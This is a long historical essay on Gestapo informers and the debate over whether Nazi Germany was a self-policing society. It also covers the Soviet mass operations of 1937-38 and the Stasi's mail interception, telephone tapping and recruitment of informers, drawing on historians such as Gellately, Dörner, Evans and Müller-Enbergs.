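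Almost all informers already belonged to the circle they reported on, and they were seldom undercover police officers. For its work against the communists, the Gestapo took over the informers of the Weimar Republic's political police, along with most of the staff and the card indexes. In the first years of the regime it added disillusioned communists who had changed sides, some of them under pressure. Others agreed to inform while in detention, to be released or to avoid being locked up again, and the Gestapo kept recruiting this way until the end of the war. Heinrich Müller, who later headed the Gestapo, told a working conference in January 1937 that the fight against communism would come to a standstill without informers. He wanted officers to consider every arrested communist a possible recruit.

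The Social Democrats suffered from informers in much the same way, although Mallmann notes a persistent myth that only communists turned informer. Even leading Social Democrats agreed to work for the Gestapo. By August 1933 the party's exiled leaders saw informers among the emigrants as a serious threat to all their activities. Over the next three years they circulated 17 lists naming 405 members they considered unreliable. Some of these suspicions were presumably wrong, but the lists give an idea of how much time the party spent looking for traitors.

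The Gestapo's headquarters did not order a network of informers in the churches until the autumn of 1941. The Gestapo rarely used blackmail to recruit the Catholic informers whose files survive. Most of them, especially the clergy, volunteered out of patriotism or sympathy with the Nazis. They generally supplied little more than pastoral letters, minutes of conferences and reports on the mood among priests and churchgoers. One exception was a priest in the diocese of Aachen, whom the Gestapo praised in 1944 for helping it prepare the round-up of a Polish resistance group.

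Foreign workers and prisoners of war became a target at about the same time. In December 1942 Himmler said the regional offices' most important task was to expand an intelligence network among foreign workers. Handlers paid informers with spirits and cigarettes, though workers from the Soviet Union usually got bread coupons. In Berlin the Gestapo also used about twenty Jewish "catchers" to hunt for Jews in hiding. It gave them weapons and papers and excused them from wearing the yellow star. They hoped the work would save them and their families from deportation. The Gestapo hardly infiltrated the conservative and aristocratic circles behind the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, because it had not thought of them as enemies. Mallmann knows of only one informer there, the doctor Paul Reckzeh, who exposed a Berlin opposition group called the Solf circle in late 1943.

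Mallmann concludes that the Gestapo broke most resistance groups with the help of informers, and that a few were usually enough because they knew their surroundings so well. Their role is hard to see in counts of case files. Mann grouped informers with the Gestapo's own observations, and many of the cases he listed under interrogation may also have begun with an informer, if the prisoner who talked had been arrested on an informer's word. One well-placed informer could lead the police to a whole network, whereas most denouncers reported one person for a single remark.

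Informer coverage was still patchy. During the war the communists rebuilt their organisation in Thuringia and the Mansfeld mining district, and the Gestapo never got an informer into it. In the autumn of 1943 the Düsseldorf office listed 155 forced labour camps with more than 100 inmates and had informers in 107 of them. Mallmann thinks it really covered fewer than half, because many people who had agreed to inform did not. Some of those recruited under threat of detention used the arrangement to go on meeting their old comrades without being arrested. The Gestapo knew of this risk but could do little about it. In June 1942 the Düsseldorf office complained of a "frightening dearth" of reports and suspected that some of its branches had almost lost contact with left-wing circles.

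## Was Nazi Germany a self-policing society?

Robert Gellately argued that so few Gestapo officers could control so many people because Germans did much of the watching themselves. In February 1994 he told an audience at the Topography of Terror foundation in Berlin that German society kept watch on itself. He had been more cautious in his book *The Gestapo and German Society*, where he wrote of "a kind of auto-policing, or at least an auto-surveillance system" (quoted in Lessmann's 1991 review).

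### The thesis and the picture it replaced

Gellately starts from the reach of Nazi law. The regime wanted to control friendships, sexual relationships and talk at home, which a small police force could not observe. Tips from the public spared officers the slow first stage of an investigation, finding a suspect. Many of the laws were so vague that people could use them in quarrels over rent, love or business. The Gestapo therefore got information even from people who did not care about Nazi aims, and the regime could enforce its racial policy whether or not the policy was popular. In this first version of the thesis, Gellately explains how the police worked and makes no claim about how much Germans liked the regime.

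Klaus-Michael Mallmann and Gerhard Paul, German historians who had studied the Saarland, went further. They described the Gestapo as an understaffed and overly bureaucratic office that struggled to keep up with its own idea of the enemy, and they wrote of a system of social self-surveillance. Paul also called Nazi Germany a "denunciation society" because he saw denunciation as the central link between the state and the population.

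All three were correcting an older view. Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, recalls that for decades after the war historians agreed that an all-embracing police apparatus had left Germans little freedom of thought or action. When Gellately began work on the files, people who had lived through the period repeatedly told him that the Gestapo had been everywhere. The historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler argued that the image of a decent but defenceless majority ruled by a band of desperadoes had given West Germans an alibi. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, suspects that historians neglected denunciation for a similar reason, since it raised the question of what each individual had contributed. Martin Broszat published an article on denunciation in 1977, but hardly anyone responded.

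The correction was overdue, but critics soon thought it had gone too far. In his review, Lessmann asked whether historians were reducing the Gestapo to a colourless "reactive organization" that processed private quarrels. Ten years later, Dörner called for a "correction of the correction".

### The remarks that nobody reported

Dörner's first objection is that someone who reads enough of the files may come to think that nearly all Germans were denouncers. Nearly all cases of malicious gossip, race defilement or listening to foreign radio began with a denunciation, while people who heard a remark and kept quiet left no file.

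This impression can be checked against figures for one year. In 1937 Gestapo offices across the Reich had to submit the number of reports they received under the Treachery Act, and the almost complete returns total 17,168. Germany had about 67 million inhabitants, so this was one report for every 3,900 people, or about 47 a day nationwide.

Nobody knows how many punishable remarks Germans made in 1937. The act could cover almost any criticism, and Dörner thinks witnesses could have reported millions of remarks. He considers it certain that they let hundreds of thousands pass. A simple calculation supports him. If witnesses reported at least half of all punishable remarks, Germans made at most about 34,000 that year, or one for every 2,000 people, which is hard to believe of any country. If one German in ten made a single such remark in front of a witness, there were 6.7 million, and the Gestapo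 heard of about one in 390.

The count leaves out complaints that party offices did not pass on, and it presumably includes some reports from officials doing their duty. But other local figures are similarly low. Evans gives between three and 51 denunciations a year for Lippe, which had 176,000 inhabitants, so the rate there never exceeded 29 per 100,000. In Düsseldorf, Ruckenbiel's index cards for "treachery" and "opposition" work out at about 23 per 100,000 a year if spread evenly over the twelve years of Nazi rule. Even if the true national figure was several times the recorded one, most people who heard a forbidden remark did not report it.

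Denunciation could still have been important. Dörner argues that a minority of denouncers was enough to keep everybody on edge, because people in any group had to reckon with the possibility that one of them was a denouncer. At the 1937 rate, twelve years would have produced about 206,000 reports, or one for every 325 inhabitants. Someone with a few hundred relatives, neighbours and workmates could therefore expect roughly one of them to have been reported, or slightly fewer if some people were reported twice.

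According to Evans, three-quarters of the malicious gossip cases before the Augsburg court in 1933 came from denunciations in pubs and bars. By the outbreak of war only a tenth did, presumably because drinkers had started to watch what they said. The number of reports is a poor guide to changes in people's willingness to denounce, because it also falls when there is less to report.

The people who did report were not representative of society. In Augsburg 42 per cent of denouncers belonged to the Nazi party, far above the party's share of the population. Women made only 16 per cent of the Treachery Act reports in Krefeld, 19 per cent in Lower Franconia and 25 per cent in the Palatinate, although popular books have described denunciation as a female speciality. Dörner also found that communists and Catholics were over-represented among the accused and party members under-represented. In Augsburg,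 however, 22 per cent of those tried for malicious gossip in the mid-1930s were party members. In general, though, supporters of the regime made a disproportionate share of the reports, and groups that had resisted it were reported disproportionately often, so "self-policing society" is a poor description.

### What a high share of denunciations can show

A small minority of denouncers could still have started most cases. Denunciations started 73 per cent of Ruckenbiel's cases and more than half of the cases in several other studies. The sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband (2001) points out in *Denunziation im Dritten Reich* that only people in somebody's private surroundings can discover what he does in private. Almost every case about private conduct must therefore begin with one of them, whatever the population thinks of the government.

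If *d* is the chance that a witness reports an offence and *p* is the chance that the police discover it by themselves, then the share of cases that begin with a denunciation is *d* / (*d* + *p*), ignoring offences discovered both ways.

| | Witnesses report | Police discover | Share begun by denunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 remarks made at home | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 1,000 slogans shouted in the street | 200 | 100 | 67% |

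In this invented example, witnesses are twenty times as willing to report the slogans as the remarks at home, yet denunciations account for a smaller share of the slogan cases because the police can hear slogans too. When *p* is close to zero, the share is close to 100 per cent even if hardly anybody denounces. The percentages from the Gestapo files therefore show how heavily the police depended on witnesses for certain offences, but not how many witnesses were willing to denounce.

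Evans makes a similar point about race defilement. He adds that Germans were cautious with strangers and tended to speak more freely at home, which may help explain why relatives and neighbours are so prominent among denouncers. A wife who reported her husband had often heard him say things he would never have said at work.

Ordinary policing gives another reason not to read too much into the percentages. In the studies Bergemann cites, citizens prompted between 70 and 90 per cent of police deployments, and nobody takes this as evidence that they strongly support the government. The comparison is loose, since a call that sends out a patrol car is not the same as the start of a political investigation. But it shows that a police force can be largely reactive without being unusual, weak or especially popular.

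Gellately's side can fairly reply that most people who call the police about a burglary want help because someone has harmed them, whereas the person who reported a joke about Göring had usually lost nothing and could have stayed silent at little risk. They find it remarkable that people in the Gestapo files came forward at all when they had no injury to complain of. But this argument is about what people reported and why, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

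Critics of the thesis also sometimes misuse the percentages. Evans cites the 26 per cent from Düsseldorf as evidence that Gestapo officers, their informers and other authorities started three-quarters of investigations. Because of how Mann chose and classified his cases, the 26 per cent is no better a measure of indifference to the regime than Ruckenbiel's 73 per cent is of enthusiasm for it.

### Who turned gossip into evidence?

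The word "self-policing" also leaves out the state. Evans objects that people denounced offenders to the authorities, not to one another, and that a denunciation would have been meaningless without an authority that would act on it.

Dörner describes in more detail what the state contributed. Within weeks in early 1933, it made criticism a crime, so people could be reported for remarks they had previously had a basic right to make. It also gave people many places to report such remarks. Denouncing someone was easier because a resident could complain at a familiar office nearby, which would pass the matter on. Dörner calls this a standing offer to denounce. When the offer lapsed in 1945, reports of malicious gossip and forbidden radio listening stopped at once.

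The timing is good evidence, because the law and the offices changed faster than the Germans' characters could have. Dörner also doubts that "denunciation society" means much, since historians know of no society without denunciation and nobody has said how much of it a society needs to qualify. Gellately, in *Denunciation as a subject of historical research*, discusses how hard it is to separate denunciation from comparable behaviour such as American whistle-blowing.

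Yet the state did not fully control the denunciations it had set off. Gellately notes that Hitler once complained that the new Reich was turning into a land of denouncers and snoopers. A regime can open offices and pass laws, but it still depends on people choosing to inform.

Much of this disagreement is about what "policing" includes. Police work involves noticing an offence, judging it and punishing it. Private Germans did a great deal of the noticing but almost none of the judging or punishing. Gellately's fallback term, "auto-surveillance", is therefore fairly defensible against Evans's objection, but "self-policing" is not.

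### Punishment without the Gestapo

Dörner also thinks that Mallmann and Paul made the Gestapo look too feeble. Its small staff mattered less if every town hall, labour exchange and party branch had to supply information. Dörner particularly objects to Gellately's claim that the official on the Jewish desk in Darmstadt was left entirely to himself. That official had the rest of the administration behind him, and the Gestapo was neither slow nor bureaucratic when it drove forward the murder of the Jews. It also had more help from informers than the early studies suggested. Evans cites research by Claire Hall on newly released files from Koblenz and Trier, where the Gestapo used paid informers extensively and kept a register of unpaid ones, about a third of whom belonged to the party or its affiliates.

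Much of the control never involved the Gestapo. Reuband describes a wider system that ran from the block warden through the party's district leadership to the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. These bodies dealt with deviance themselves, and he thinks they may have mattered more in daily life than the Gestapo, many of whose cases were trivial and led only to a warning or to nothing. Schmiechen-Ackermann (2000), in *Der „Blockwart“*, likewise regards the block warden as important in keeping the regime in power.

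The party had about 200,000 block wardens in 1935 and, counting their deputies and assistants, two million by the start of the war. They could stop a family's welfare payments or report people to the district office. In factories, officials of the German Labour Front could lengthen a worker's hours, block his promotion or move him to an unpleasant job. Employers had a harsher option in the late 1930s. According to Evans, they could send workers who asked for more money, or who were overheard criticising their bosses or the regime, to build fortifications on the western border in twelve-hour shifts. People may therefore have been punished for remarks that appear in no Gestapo file. The number of Treachery Act reports understates both how often Germans informed on one another and how often they were punished for what they said.

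This is probably the most damaging objection to a thesis built on Gestapo files, but it is hard to quantify. Block wardens hardly appear in Ruckenbiel's cases, and his files do not show whether the wardens settled complaints themselves, as Reuband's view would suggest.

The wardens are also hard to classify as either state or society. There were two million of them in a population of 80 million, or one in forty, and they watched their own streets for the party. Evans counts them as part of the apparatus of coercion, but someone who favoured Gellately's account could equally count them as neighbours watching neighbours. Evans himself estimates that several million Germans took some part in coercion, and insists only that they remained a minority.

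Lambert (2015), in *The Third Reich*, thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of both an active Gestapo and an active public. He argues that terror came from above, through a wide range of authorities and measures. His account includes the courts, employers and welfare offices that the debate had neglected, but it explains less well how any of them learned what people said at home.

### Did denunciation mean consent?

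At first Gellately was careful to separate denunciation from agreement with the regime. In *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997), he wrote that the new findings should make historians rethink what they meant by willingness, consent and support in a modern dictatorship. He later argued, in *Backing Hitler* (2001) and a 2005 essay, both of which Evans quotes, that the Nazis had not needed widespread terror against the population to establish themselves. In his view, they moved in step with what most people wanted or would tolerate, and aimed their terror at small groups of outsiders. He took the 99 per cent votes for Hitler in the regime's plebiscites as remarkable evidence of popular backing.

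Evans disputes this. In 1933 the largest group of camp prisoners were communists, and the Nazis arrested, tortured and killed Social Democrats too. The two parties had won 13.1 million votes in November 1932, against 11.7 million for the Nazis, so it makes little sense to call their supporters a marginal minority. In the plebiscites, stormtroopers marched voters to the polls, and many polling stations had no booths or labelled them as places for traitors.

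He also says historians argue in a circle when they infer consent from the small size of the Gestapo and the camps. If they count only these two as repression, they will conclude that most Germans escaped it. By 1935 ordinary courts had taken over much of the repression. Fewer than 4,000 of the people detained in the first wave of arrests were still in the camps by then, while state prisons held 23,000 inmates whom the authorities classified as political.

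Evans's last argument, for which he quotes the historian Dick Geary, is that consent can be measured only where people have real alternatives. This is persuasive, but it also limits what Evans can claim. If fear makes visible support unreliable evidence, it makes silence unreliable too, since a quiet neighbour may have been a frightened opponent or a contented supporter. Evans has better evidence for working-class Germans, because unions and left-wing parties reappeared almost as soon as the regime fell. There is no equally simple test for the middle classes.

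Reuband's position shows that the regime's popularity is a separate question from how common denunciation was. He rejects the claim that denunciation was a mass phenomenon, yet he and Eric Johnson concluded from a survey of elderly Germans that Hitler had been immensely popular. Evans disputes that conclusion, partly because most of the respondents had been children or very young adults under Nazism. Reuband's views are still consistent, because people can support a government without reporting their neighbours to it. A quarrel over a shared staircase can also lead someone to report a neighbour to a government they don't support.

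### Common ground

The two sides now agree more about how the Gestapo worked than their slogans suggest. Nobody in the debate defends the 1950s picture of an all-seeing Gestapo. Dörner, the most detailed critic of the self-policing thesis, agrees that the authorities could hardly have prosecuted a large part of the speech and contact offences without reports from the public, and Ruckenbiel calls denunciations indispensable to the fight against everyday protest. Gellately had said from the start that denouncers often acted for private reasons.

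The critics have also established a distinction that the early studies left vague. The share of cases that came from the public measures how much the police depended on witnesses, while the number of reports per inhabitant is a better, though still incomplete, guide to how common denunciation was. By these measures, the Gestapo depended heavily on the public for offences of talk and private contact, but reports to it were rare.

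Historians still disagree about how far Germans supported the regime, but their debate no longer centers on the Gestapo's files. Schneider's *Kontroversen um die ›Volksgemeinschaft‹* (2020) describes a newer dispute over the *Volksgemeinschaft*, the "people's community" the Nazis claimed to be building, and over how much the term can explain.

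## What could political police do without reports from the public?

The Gestapo depended on the public to report illegal talk and private contact. But its largest campaigns targeted people it could identify without such reports. The Soviet political police went further and arrested people by quota.

### The destruction of the German left

The Communist and Social Democratic parties were legal until 1933, with offices, newspapers, election candidates and hundreds of thousands of paying members. The Weimar Republic's political police already kept card indexes on the communists. On the night of the Reichstag fire, 27 February 1933, the Berlin police began arresting communist officials from lists they had prepared. Around 100,000 Germans went to prison that year, most of them communists and Social Democrats, according to a review of Evans's work, Pacific Standard's *Was Nazi Germany Everyone's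 Fault?* The police also had help from the stormtroopers, who numbered three million by 1934 according to another review, Quarterly Review's *Nazi Germany, some conflicting perspectives*.

Each arrest could produce more names. Police and stormtroopers seized membership lists and letters from party offices, and Evans describes frequent searches for subversive literature. Interrogators then asked prisoners, often under torture, who had given them leaflets and who collected their dues. In Mann's Düsseldorf sample, statements made under interrogation started about half as many cases as reports from the public did.

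The length of such a chain depends on how many new arrests each prisoner's statement leads to. Suppose every two prisoners lead to one new arrest on average. A first list of 1,000 people then leads to 500 more arrests, those lead to 250, and the total approaches 2,000. If each prisoner leads to more than one new arrest on average, the chain continues until there are no members left to arrest. The communists tried to shorten the chain by reorganising into small groups whose members knew few others.

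The police still needed tips to find people who had gone underground, even those whose identities they knew. They arrested Ernst Thälmann, the communist leader, on 3 March 1933 after a neighbour of his hosts reported where he was staying.

Men like Thälmann seldom appear in the files that historians have used to measure denunciation. Dörner notes that the regime charged the leading functionaries it caught with high treason or sent them to a concentration camp without trial, so few were accused under the Treachery Act. Studies of Treachery Act cases therefore miss many of the opponents the regime took most seriously.

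The Stasi also got names from its prisoners. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a collection of essays on the East German secret police, its interrogators used physical violence in the early 1950s, as their Soviet instructors had taught them. Later they relied more on sleep deprivation and on threats, for example to have a prisoner's children adopted. They also kept prisoners in isolation for long periods and then moved them in with a cell informer, a fellow prisoner who worked for the Stasi. Many confided in him just to have someone to talk to, and his job was to get them to name accomplices. Investigators kept his reports in a separate file that the prosecutor was forbidden to see.

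### The deportation of German Jews

The Nazi state collected much of its information about Jews from Jews themselves, under threat of punishment. A decree of April 1938 required them to declare property worth more than 5,000 marks. Later that year they had to apply for identity cards marked with a J. The census of May 1939 included questions about Jewish grandparents, although historians disagree about how far the Gestapo used the answers to find people. From July 1939 most people classed as Jews under the Nuremberg Laws had to belong to the Reichsvereinigung, an organisation under Gestapo control that kept a card index of its members.

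The Gestapo did not need reports from neighbours to organise the systematic deportations of Jews from Germany that began in October 1941. It decided how many people each transport would take and which groups to exempt for the time being. In Berlin and other cities, it made the staff of the Jewish organisations supply names and addresses. The people selected had to list everything they owned on a long form, which the finance authorities used to confiscate their property. They then reported to an assembly point, or officers fetched them from their homes.

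Denouncers became important again when Jews went into hiding, as some 10,000 to 12,000 did in Germany. Perhaps 5,000 of them survived. The Gestapo could learn from the registers who was missing, but not where they were. Dörner points out that denouncers in these cases did not have to allege an offence, only report that a Jew was there. The Gestapo's Jewish "catchers" also helped it find people in hiding, since they could recognise them in the street despite their false papers.

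### The Soviet mass operations of 1937 and 1938

In 1937 Stalin was expecting a war. *The Great Terror*, a Hoover Institution chapter on Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the Soviet political police (the NKVD), explains that Stalin wanted to deprive a potential "fifth column" of its social base. Oleg Khlevniuk's biography *Stalin* describes the series of operations that followed, each aimed at a different group and approved by the Politburo, the party's leading body. Earlier in the year the police had mainly arrested officials and former oppositionists, but from August they arrested hundreds of thousands of ordinary citizens. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* calculates that the party elite made up a small fraction of one per cent of the victims, and describes the average victim as someone with a normal job and an average life.

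The largest operation began in early July, when Moscow told regional officials to register and count former kulaks (peasants the state had dispossessed as too rich) and criminals who had returned home. On 30 July Ezhov signed Order No. 00447. According to *Mass Repressions*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the order also covered church activists, former oppositionists and people the state had punished before. It set each region one quota for executions and another for long terms in camps or prisons. Arrests were to start on 5 August, and local panels called troikas would pass sentence in shortened proceedings.

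The first quotas came to about 269,000 people, of whom 76,000 were to be shot. Regional chiefs asked for more, Moscow usually agreed, and the troikas eventually sentenced about 767,000 people under this order.

An NKVD officer with a quota to fill could start with the agency's card indexes, which already listed many former kulaks, prisoners and members of banned parties. Interrogators then forced the people he arrested to confess and name others. Because the interrogators needed more arrests, a Soviet prisoner could name anyone he had ever met, whereas a German communist could run out of comrades to betray.

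In other operations, the police selected people by nationality or family. The "Polish operation" targeted Soviet citizens of Polish origin, Polish emigrants, people with personal or professional ties to Poland, and some who merely lived near the border. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* gives totals of 143,810 arrests and 111,071 executions after sixteen months, so the police shot more than three-quarters of those they arrested. A separate order of August 1937 targeted the wives of "traitors to the Fatherland", whom the police could find using only their husbands' files.

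Khlevniuk and other historians of these operations conclude that denunciations played a small part in them. But Wendy Goldman's *Inventing the Enemy* (2011), a study of five Moscow factories, describes how workers and party members accused one another at meetings and in letters, sometimes to forestall accusations against themselves. Goldman argues that this helped to spread the terror.

The two findings concern partly different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many factory accusations were against colleagues and party members, whereas Order 00447 was mainly directed at groups the police had already registered. But the groups overlapped. For example, a workmate could reveal that someone had concealed a kulak father, and that person might then fit one of the order's categories. The card indexes presumably also contained earlier reports from informers and neighbours. Denunciations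 may therefore have contributed more than the arrest papers suggest, but Moscow's quotas largely determined how many people the police arrested.

### Known groups and unknown dissent

Police can use records to find members of a known group. Party membership, descent, previous convictions and foreign birthplaces are all written down, often before anyone thought them dangerous. This method catches many people who have done nothing, which matters little to a regime that wants to remove the whole group. Records don't reveal that a party member with a clean record has begun to make jokes about the leader at home. To discover his opinion, somebody has to overhear it or read it in a letter.

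People sometimes put their own dissent on record. In the 1980s growing numbers of East Germans applied to emigrate, and their application forms gave the authorities their names and addresses. Fighting this movement became one of the Stasi's main tasks. The Bundesarchiv volume reports that 2,572 people stood trial in 1988 after Stasi investigations. Courts convicted 995 of them, or 39 per cent, of three offences, such as "interference with state or social activity", that were mostly used to punish persistent applicants.

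The Stasi could look for undeclared dissent by using its informers, opening letters or tapping telephones. The three departments chiefly responsible for interception had about 5,900 staff in 1989, nearly as many as the whole Gestapo had in March 1937. But one of the three, Main Department III, mostly monitored Western communications.

### Opening letters

The Stasi's Department M, which inspected the mail, had just over 500 staff in Berlin and about three times as many in the regions. They worked under the name "Department 12" of the East German postal service, in closed rooms inside post offices that ordinary postal workers could not enter. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, Stasi officers in postal uniforms filtered all the letters in the country's 15 letter-sorting offices. They looked more closely at international mail and at letters to or from East Berlin and the regional capitals.

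Staff first selected letters by address, handwriting or the appearance of the envelope. Machines then steamed the chosen letters open, and staff read them, sometimes tested them for secret writing, and copied the passages that interested them. Other machines glued the envelopes shut. The letters were supposed to be back in the post within twelve hours. *Schaubild Postkontrolle*, a diagram of the process from the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt, shows that some never returned, including letters to Western media. If officers had seen a suspect post a letter, they could have the whole postbox emptied to get it.

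Arno Polzin, who describes this work in the Bundesarchiv volume, quotes an internal Stasi thesis on the 1970s, which claims that one officer could sort 4,000 to 6,000 envelopes in a shift and one reader got through about 800 letters a day. In an eight-hour shift, this would allow five to seven seconds for each envelope and 36 seconds for each letter. Polzin doubts that anyone could keep up the reading rate, given the variety of handwriting and an ever longer list of things to look for.

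In the 1980s the Stasi's Leipzig regional office had machines that could open and close up to 1,000 letters per shift. If all 15 regional offices had matched that, they could have processed 15,000 letters per shift, or fewer than one for every 1,000 East Germans. Polzin says the Stasi didn't have enough staff to do even that.

### Tapping telephones

At first the Stasi listened to few private calls. In November 1952 the head of the border police complained to Erich Mielke, then the ministry's second-in-command, that people could call West Germany without any monitoring, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monitoring Telephone Traffic with the Federal Republic*. By 1989 Department 26, which tapped domestic calls, had about 1,000 staff. It generally tapped a line after another Stasi unit gave it the name or number of somebody that unit was already interested in.

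Tapping let the Stasi monitor conversations without relying on a witness, but staff still had to listen to them. Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* describes how staff in the 1960s wrote down conversations by hand as they listened through headphones. Tape recorders let them listen later, but they had to rewind and replay the tapes to separate useful information from talk about relatives. Tape was scarce, so they typed up what they wanted and reused the tapes.

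On one day in October 1978, a unit monitoring 14 telephone lines between West and East Berlin recorded 783 calls. It obtained 92 reports on people's mood and opinions and 33 items that it considered significant, or only about one for every 24 calls. One of these items was a planned escape to the West, so monitoring a whole group of lines could uncover something that nobody had reported.

Schmole also found regional returns for the first nine months of 1989.

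| Region | Calls tapped | Transcripts | Transcripts per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl-Marx-Stadt | 444,000 | 10,266 | 2.3 |
| Leipzig | 248,325 | 14,945 | 6.0 |

The Leipzig office tapped about 900 calls a day in a region of well over a million people. At three minutes a call, listening once to nine months of these calls would have taken about 12,400 hours, roughly the working time of eight people over that period. The office could manage this because it had chosen which lines to tap. No machine could yet do the listening, so if a large city made 500,000 three-minute calls a day, the Stasi would have needed more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to hear them all, three times the whole staff of Department 26.

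The two historians disagree about the technical limit. Polzin says the Stasi could have tapped at most 4,000 calls at once in the late 1980s, while Schmole gives nearly 20,000 for East Berlin alone. The two may be counting different things, since the equipment could have been connected to many more lines than were in use at any moment. Either way, staff were the tighter limit. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, by the early 1980s Department 26 lacked the people and equipment to carry out its surveillance orders inside East Germany, and in 1983 it had to give up its work against the West.

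The telephone network also limited what the Stasi could hear. Schmole writes that 1.3 million applications for a telephone were waiting at the end of the 1980s, some for ten years or more, so many private conversations never took place on a line the Stasi could tap. Hidden microphones could record people at home, but installing them took more work than tapping a telephone and required separate approval. In the same nine months, the Leipzig office produced only 362 reports from microphones.

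Technical surveillance also depended on informers. Engineers who dismantled the tapping system after 1989 estimated that more than 1,000 unofficial collaborators had worked in the postal service's telephone branch, where they connected lines and spied on their colleagues. In Leipzig, informers helped Department 26 with 1,076 of its "measures" between January and September 1989.

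## How did the Stasi recruit and run its unofficial collaborators, and who refused?

Besides opening letters and tapping telephones, the Stasi wanted to find out what suspected opponents were thinking and to influence them. Technology could not do this, Helmut Müller-Enbergs writes in a chapter of *Aktenlage* (Henke and Engelmann, 1995), citing a 1973 study from the Stasi's law school. His chapter compares the rules for handling informers to what officers did in practice. In 1988, about 12,000 officers handled informers.

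### Categories of collaborator

Erich Mielke signed all five of the Stasi's general guidelines on informers, which date from 1950, 1952, 1958, 1968 and 1979. Guideline 1/79 applied from January 1980 until the Stasi's end and used these categories:

| Category | Main task |
|---|---|
| IMS | Watched a workplace, institution or other assigned area |
| IME | Carried out special assignments, for example as an expert or observer |
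| FIM | Led a group of other informers |
| IMB | Worked directly against suspected opponents |
| IMK | Provided a flat, address or telephone, or guarded meetings |
| HIM | Worked for the Stasi full-time for regular pay, with a sham job as cover |
| GMS | Took simpler tasks off the informers' hands |

Müller-Enbergs calculates that in 1986 about 80 per cent of collaborators watched over an assigned area, 18 per cent provided flats and similar support, and 2 per cent worked directly against suspected opponents. None of them knew the term IM, which the Stasi used only internally.

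The Stasi could move a collaborator from one category to another. For *The Stasi legacy*, Miller (1997) interviewed ten former informers and read the Stasi's files on eight of them. One, a prison employee with the cover name "Fuchs", began as an IMS and later led other informers in the prison. When he changed jobs in 1985, the Stasi made him an IMS again.

### Recruiting "Stephana"

In October 1984 the Stasi's Potsdam office wrote a profile of an informer it had yet to find, someone who could learn what the city's Catholic clergy intended, help to control them and play them off against one another. The rules required officers to start with a task and look for a suitable person, rather than recruit someone willing and then find a use for him. The 1952 guideline had already called for special caution with volunteers.

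The woman who became "Stephana" first came to the Stasi's attention during a witness interview. Captain Wolfram Lehmann then secretly investigated her. He checked the Stasi's records, identified her relatives and collected a copy of her personnel file from work, notes of her discussions with the city council, and other informers' reports about her. From July 1985 he planned a series of conversations to win her trust. She told him about young Catholics in Potsdam during these conversations, before she had agreed to work for the Stasi.

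In late September Lehmann sent his superior a written proposal. He thought "Stephana" suitable because she knew all the Catholic clergy personally and was sociable, determined and conscientious. He judged her honest because she talked openly to him, and reliable because she kept their appointments. He gave her motives as "common interests" and a wish to make amends for an offence. This wording makes her decision sound freer than it may have been, since an officer who knew of the offence could presumably have caused her trouble over it.

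The proposal also set out the date and course of the recruitment talk, how the two would contact each other, and her first task, listing the Catholic priests working in Potsdam. The head of the department approved it. By 9 October "Stephana" had agreed, on condition that Lehmann fully respect her religious feelings. Finding and recruiting her had taken the Stasi almost a year. Her working file eventually ran to more than 430 sheets.

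### The approach and the pledge

Teaching material from the BStU describes how Stasi officers prepared for recruitment conversations by choosing arguments to suit each candidate and noting how to respond to hesitation or refusal. They told some candidates that they would be helping to secure world peace, and others that they would be tracking down enemies of the republic. They quite often threatened candidates with disadvantages or promised them favours.

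One of the people Miller interviewed, "Rolf", was an environmentalist who criticised East Germany's pollution but still believed the state could change. When officers first spoke to him, they asked whether he had noticed anything suspicious near a Soviet training ground. He mentioned the number of cars, since driving there was forbidden, and they told him this was just the kind of information they needed. They began the later recruitment talk by discussing the recent Reykjavik summit and environmental problems. "Rolf" came away thinking he would help prevent espionage and could tell the Stasi about environmental failings, but it soon wanted him to report on people he knew.

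Recruits usually wrote out a pledge, sometimes from dictation, and took a cover name. According to the Gedenkbibliothek's account of a talk by Müller-Enbergs, 60 per cent gave the pledge in writing. Officers did not insist on a written pledge if it might put a candidate off. They waived it for the physicist Robert Havemann because he had already helped them for years, and for the writer Christa Wolf because the secrecy made her visibly uncomfortable. Havemann later became a prominent dissident, and the Stasi persecuted him.

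For many recruits, the pledge made it harder to change their minds. "Thaer" told Miller that he had doubts after signing but regarded the matter as settled. The pledge often mentioned legal consequences for breaking it. Handlers also gave new informers a task straight away. "Theodor", who signed in November 1975, had to report on a lieutenant colonel and his family, including their hobbies, travel and political contradictions. "Theodor" had tried to exclude information about his own relatives, but when his handler replied that this was incompatible with the work, he began to talk about them at once.

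### Meetings, rewards and the end of contact

Under Guideline 1/79, handlers had to meet informers in safe flats. An informer was supposed to report orally first and then in writing. Afterwards the handler wrote his own report on the meeting, describing the informer's behaviour, analysing the information supplied and noting any problems. Handlers also had to check regularly and secretly whether their informers were honest.

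Few informers received a regular wage, though Miller found that many got regular bonuses and presents. One handler gave the informer "Sonnenblume" champagne and flowers for International Women's Day in 1978, and noted that she seemed genuinely pleased. The Stasi preferred favours that created a sense of obligation, such as helping one candidate find her child a place in a psychiatric clinic. Its instructors thought poorly of people who wanted only money, because an officer would have to keep paying them to keep them interested.

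Contact lasted six to ten years on average, or longer, according to the archive's notes on Hempel's dissertation, an internal Stasi study of informers' motives. A handler could end it if an informer lied, refused to continue, was no longer likely to be useful, or had told others about the connection. Informers could also withdraw, as "Rolf" eventually did after finding it harder and harder to believe in the purpose the officers had offered him.

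### What the informers delivered

Mielke complained for decades that officers ignored the rules. In 1981 he said that many meetings still took place outside safe flats and that officers did not check whether informers' reports were true. Müller-Enbergs is more sympathetic to the officers, arguing that each new guideline added rules and that they could not follow them all and still do their work.

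The information was often poor. In 1957 the Stasi's leadership considered 90 per cent of it unusable, and in 1972 Mielke still called its lack of relevance the main problem. Two years later he complained that his officers paid too much attention to the number of reports, which was predictable because the Stasi judged handlers by figures they could increase without learning anything useful. In August 1954, after a wave of mass recruitment, senior officers had calculated that if recruitment continued at the same pace, half of all East Germans would have been informers at some time by 1963.

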